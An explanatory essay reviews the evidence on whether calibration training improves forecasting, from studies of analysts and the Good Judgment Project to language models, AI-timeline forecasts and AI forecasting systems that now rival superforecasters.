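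The course teaches people to check their stated confidence in an answer by imagining two bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right. The other pays $1,000 if they win on a spin of a wheel, with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. If they would rather bet on their answer, their stated confidence is too low, and if they prefer the wheel, it is too high. They adjust it until they have no preference. They also practise assuming that their answer is wrong and explaining why.

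Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities. They also gave 20 ranges, each of which was meant to contain a single city's population with 90% confidence. The researchers matched the before and after questions for difficulty or familiarity.

The course seemed to work very well on the ranges. The analysts began overconfident, with ranges that were too narrow, and their bias shrank by 1.17 standard deviations, a large effect. But they began underconfident on the true-or-false questions and became more so, by 0.37 standard deviations. Their accuracy on these questions also fell from 80% to 76%, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

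Averaged over the two tasks, the analysts' bias fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1. The final figure is close to zero because underconfidence on one task cancelled overconfidence on the other, so it overstates how well calibrated the analysts became. Those who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.10 for bias). Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general but no better at telling when they were likely to be right.

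The course's content makes this plausible. It repeatedly warns trainees about overconfidence, tells them to start with extremely wide ranges, and has them look only for reasons they might be wrong. This is good advice for most beginners, but an earlier analysis of over 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts had found that the analysts were underconfident.

The study had no control group, so some of the change might have come from taking a similar test twice. Most of the analysts also took the second test within five days of finishing, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

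The course's standard for success is another reason for caution about Hubbard's figures. The course considers trainees not yet calibrated if their number of right answers out of 20 differs from the number they expected by more than two. Someone who says 75% on every question but is right 65% of the time would still pass about 59% of the time, compared with 81% for someone who is perfectly calibrated. If Hubbard counted successes in a similar way, his 80% could include many people who were still overconfident, especially since trainees take several tests.

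### An hour on how to forecast

The best evidence that brief training can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which used a different kind of lesson. This university team competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence between 2011 and 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to no training or up to an hour of it, then asked them 100 to 150 questions a year on world politics and economics. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better in each of the four years. Muehlhauser found this study "especially compelling" when planning the app.

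The comparison covers only forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and most participants were highly educated men. But random assignment and four years of results on real events make it much stronger evidence than the football tournament.

However, the training was a lesson in forecasting rather than a calibration quiz. It explained calibration and common biases, and taught people to average independent estimates and to ask how often similar events had happened before. In the final year, trained forecasters reported which principles they had used, and those who said they looked for similar past events made more accurate forecasts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the training helped partly by showing people where to find relevant information. Mellers et al. (2014) found that the training improved calibration and also discrimination, which people can't improve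 just by lowering all their probabilities.

Practice alone helped less than training. Among forecasters with the same training, or none, those who returned for another year of the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. PredictionBook's heaviest users also improved little with practice.

### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of teaching, all called calibration training. Martin and Mandel's participants received scores and a summary of their bias, Hubbard's students also learned techniques that mostly lower confidence, and the Good Judgment Project taught people how to research a forecast. It would not be surprising if only the training in research reliably improved accuracy.

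Training that makes people more cautious will look effective if they start out overconfident and harmful if they start out underconfident. The football result could reflect such added caution, since its gains included a reduction in overconfidence, but it could also reflect a real improvement in the students' judgment. Kelly and Mandel suggest distinguishing the two by training people on hard questions and testing them on easy ones. If people have only learned to be less confident, they should become underconfident on the easy questions.

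Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The football study was small and found a modest effect, while Martin and Mandel had almost ten times as many participants. But Mandel was an author of both the negative study and the mixed one, and both used questions about city populations. Other researchers using questions on other topics might get different results.

### Language models play the game

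Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, tested the Credence Calibration Game on four language models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5. Each model first answered questions from two standard tests, one of chemistry and computer science and one of trivia, and stated its confidence. It then played the game, and after each question it received its score and a message such as "You are currently overconfident". Finally, it took the tests again with a summary of its game results in the prompt. The researchers did not change the models' weights, so any improvement had to come from the prompt.

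The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for every model on both tests, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The larger Llama model's gap on trivia halved, from 18 points to 9. But the smaller Llama model, which answered only about 30% of the science questions correctly, still had a gap of 54 points after playing, down from 62. Accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight cases.

Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that deducted only as many points for a wrong answer as it awarded for a right one. Saying 99% every time maximises the score under that rule, so a model that had learned to play well should have become more overconfident. Instead, the gap shrank by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.5 under the real rule. The scoring incentives therefore can't explain most of the improvement, and a more likely cause is that the model was told plainly that it was overconfident.

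The smaller Qwen model's results support the same conclusion. In the version with equal rewards and penalties, the model improved about as much after five questions as after fifty, which looks more like following a hint than learning from practice. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank on both the science test and trivia, but its discrimination improved on the science test and got worse on trivia.

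## Does calibration practice improve judgment about AI?

The training experiments used questions that researchers could settle within weeks or months. Many LessWrong members care more about when AI will be able to replace human researchers and how dangerous it will be. None of the experiments tested judgments of that kind, so the case for practising depends partly on argument rather than experimental evidence.

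### The argument from overconfidence

In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser (2012) described scientists who agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, then confidently told him that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. He thought they were mistaking their ignorance of how to solve a problem for evidence that it was extremely hard. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. Muehlhauser thought that someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should widen their range of dates in both directions instead of predicting a later date.

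He recommended calibration training on any subject, with plenty of predictions that things would *not* happen. A reader asked how anyone could know whether practice on short-term questions would help with long-term ones. A commenter replied that most people are wildly overconfident, so anything that lowers their confidence should usually bring them closer to the truth. The commenter knew of studies in which training on one subject helped with another, but of none that went from short-term to long-term predictions. They also suspected that the quality of the evidence matters more than the time until the outcome. If so, people can prepare for long-term questions by practising on short-term ones they know very little about. Critch similarly hoped that feelings of certainty would work alike across subjects.

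The argument assumes that people are overconfident about AI. Lists of failed predictions can't show this because they leave out the pessimists who were right. When a commenter pointed this out, Muehlhauser withdrew his claim that the scientists were overconfident. He kept the narrower claim that people contradict themselves if they say they know little about the future but are sure a technology is at least some number of years away.

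It is also unclear what lower confidence means for a date. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of arriving in each of the next 50 years can't move every figure towards 50%, because the total would far exceed 100%. They can only spread the same 100% over more years. Muehlhauser cited research on how to widen numerical ranges. People's 80% ranges typically contain the true value 30% to 40% of the time, and estimating the low and high ends separately raised this to nearly 60%, which is still overconfident.

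### Why AI questions may be different

An election forecaster can consult polls and the results of many earlier elections, but there is no comparable evidence for predicting the arrival of AI that replaces human researchers. Learning how far to trust a poll may teach someone very little about how far to trust an argument about an unprecedented event.

Calibration also grades only the questions that somebody thought to ask. In February 2018 Alexander decided that his yearly predictions were nearing "the limit of their usefulness" and made a list for the next five years, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) reproduced. A rival blogger answered many of the same questions and compared the results in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023). These were their yes-or-no predictions about AI:

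| By February 2023 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can hail a driverless car in one or more US cities | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Same, in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
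| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft, a strategy game | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes |

Alexander's Brier score on these six is 0.06, which is excellent, and his rival's is 0.17. But four of the six depended on self-driving cars, so the list mostly tested one belief about how fast that technology would develop. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks before the deadline, but none of the six concerned language models, so Alexander could have scored perfectly without foreseeing the most important development in the field.

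A further problem is that one mistaken assumption can make several forecasts fail together. The rival blogger's financial forecasts included twelve ranges that should each have contained the answer with 80% probability. Four missed, those for the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, Nvidia's revenue and expected inflation. The blogger had expected prices to rise by less than 10% over the five years, but they rose by 20%, and that one mistake seemed enough to explain all four misses. Four misses out of twelve is not strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster would miss at least four about one time in five even if the questions were independent. But one surprise about the pace of AI research could spoil a whole list of AI forecasts, as the length of the lockdown spoiled much of Alexander's list for 2020.

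### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best available test involves people who were already very good at forecasting. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in organised forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

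Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
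| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results were related. If four independent events each have a 10% chance, all four will happen one time in ten thousand. If all four depend on a single development, such as language models improving faster than expected, they will happen together one time in ten. The four results were probably much closer to the second case, so a well-calibrated group could have been this wrong through bad luck.

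More caution would have helped only a little. A superforecaster who moved a 2.3% forecast a tenth of the way towards 50% would have given the Olympiad result a probability of about 7%. The domain experts did better mainly because they expected faster progress.

A general rule about technology would not have helped either, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. On PredictionBook, events predicted years in advance had happened less often than users expected. Someone who learned from this to lower their probabilities for every new technology would have made better forecasts about climate technology and even worse ones about AI.

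AI experts have not always been too conservative. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 experts when AI would reach various milestones. By 2023, only one milestone, on the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside their 90% ranges. A later analysis gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than answering 50% every time, but moving all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse. So forecasters entering the 2022 tournament had no obvious correction to learn from that survey.

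Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

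The tournament also tested whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero. Readers therefore can't settle the disagreement about those risks by siding with the more accurate forecasters, who were as divided as everyone else. The result doesn't show that accuracy is useless for judging long-term risks, because nobody yet knows which estimates are right.

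The disagreement was large. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median among AI experts was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, though only nine experts answered.

### Can anyone grade a date for transformative AI?

The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a major milestone years before the start of the superforecasters' range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving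 before 2029.

A calibration plot can't be used to judge this forecast, because the milestone will arrive only once, and one result isn't enough to measure anyone's calibration. Repeating the forecast every quarter doesn't help, because every prediction is about the same event.

Adding colleagues' forecasts helps little, because they are reacting to the same evidence. In November all the authors changed their dates after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If METR's estimate of the rate is badly wrong, all the new dates could be wrong too.

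Even the single result might be hard to judge. The forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much, so a slowdown would leave it ungraded, like the conditional predictions that Alexander throws out. The milestone also depends on what a company would prefer to do, and outsiders may never see that preference tested.

The outcome could still help people choose between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 and another gives 10%. If it arrives that year, the first gave six times as much probability to what happened as the second did. If it doesn't, the second did better, having given 90% to what happened while the first gave 40%. Either result is a reason to trust one forecaster more and the other less, but it wouldn't show whether 60% or 10% was the right probability.

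This difficulty has already arisen with the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026. In 2012, Muehlhauser's post had used it as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could estimate. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, whose median was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. The proof is consistent with that forecast, since 60% predictions should usually come true. But an expert who spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years would have given the first year only about 4%.

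### Scoring the questions that resolve sooner

People who want feedback on their judgment about AI can practise on AI questions with early deadlines. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) offers about 30 such questions. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had noticed that people with confident opinions about AI tended to express them vaguely. They would say that AI can never reason, but avoid claims that events could refute, such as that it will never beat a human at Go. Half of his questions ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that should contain the answer with 90% confidence. He promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their predictions were doing.

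With about 15 90% ranges, a calibrated reader should expect one or two misses, and would see four or more only about 6% of the time if the questions were independent. A reader with four misses has some reason to suspect their ranges are too narrow. But if all four missed because AI progressed faster than they expected, the better lesson may be that they underestimated the speed of progress.

Recorded forecasts can expose such an error quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by early March her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative. Later in the year she decided that AI could also get a mathematics paper into a top journal, which she had predicted it could not do, though on inspection this was more ambiguous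 than she had assumed.

Grading a list of AI predictions halfway through the year turns up more cases of surprisingly fast progress than of surprisingly slow progress. This is because a prediction that AI won't do something by December can fail in March, but a prediction that it will do something can't fail until the year is over.

The lesson from short-term results can change quickly. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the pace in its scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised this to 70% to 90%. By November, Lifland and his colleagues thought the speed-up from AI's own contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The last comparison uses a different measure, so the three figures don't form a single trend. Still, someone who had pushed their forecast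 dates back a long way after the first assessment would probably have regretted it by the third.

Eli Lifland's own history is better evidence for keeping score. He began forecasting actively on Metaculus in 2020. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, which covers the period to 2022, he explained that AI's unexpectedly good results on the MATH test had helped move his median date for advanced AI earlier, to 2050. After this short-term miss, he revised his forecast in what now looks like the right direction. But even with two years of practice, he seems to have revised it too little, because his current forecast for AI researchers is more than twenty years earlier.

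Researchers can also predict the results of their own experiments. These predictions resolve in days or weeks and are closer to the judgments researchers make at work. One alignment team in the research training programme MATS used PredictionBook to forecast what it would find inside neural networks. The team found the site clunky and hard to coordinate on, which delayed its planned review of the results. It later added Fatebook to its Slack workspace. A researcher who finds that only half of their 80% predictions about experiments come true should probably run more of the checks that seem unnecessary.

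Public commentators rarely submit their predictions to this kind of grading, so others have started grading them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracked 12 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by August, and only one of those had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate may be a poor guide to how accurate commentators are in general.

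The main difficulty is that most commentators don't give probabilities, and a larger collection would not solve that. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". A grader can mark this right or wrong, but must guess whether "for sure" meant 99% or just enthusiasm. Lifland's record is much more useful because he gave numbers with his forecasts. One of his readers urged him to publish an updated version now that he is becoming a public figure.

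### AI forecasters catch up with the experts

People who train themselves now have competition from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It scored higher than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, many of which concern one-off events.

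The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. It has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data don't show a difference, so humans could still have a modest advantage.

Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The two tests are strong evidence that AI has nearly or completely caught up on this type of question.

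AI forecasting is also cheap. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one system whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it estimated a 7% chance. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and nobody can check them for years. But a person who only wants a good estimate on an ordinary question now has less reason to spend years learning to produce one.

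As with people, it is unclear whether AI systems' forecasting skill transfers to other kinds of questions. Their records, like those of human superforecasters, come mostly from well-defined questions with near deadlines. Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the next task is to learn how AI systems' success declines on less conventional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

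He has already had to decide whether to trust the two systems on AI. When he asked about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts, reasoning that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. The tournament results support his second reason, but he admitted it was "a bad look" to reject the forecast the first time it challenged his worldview.

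Anyone who uses these systems will face similar choices and can keep a record of them. Whenever they disagree with the system, they can write down both probabilities, then later compare the two Brier scores by subject to see where their own forecasts were more accurate.
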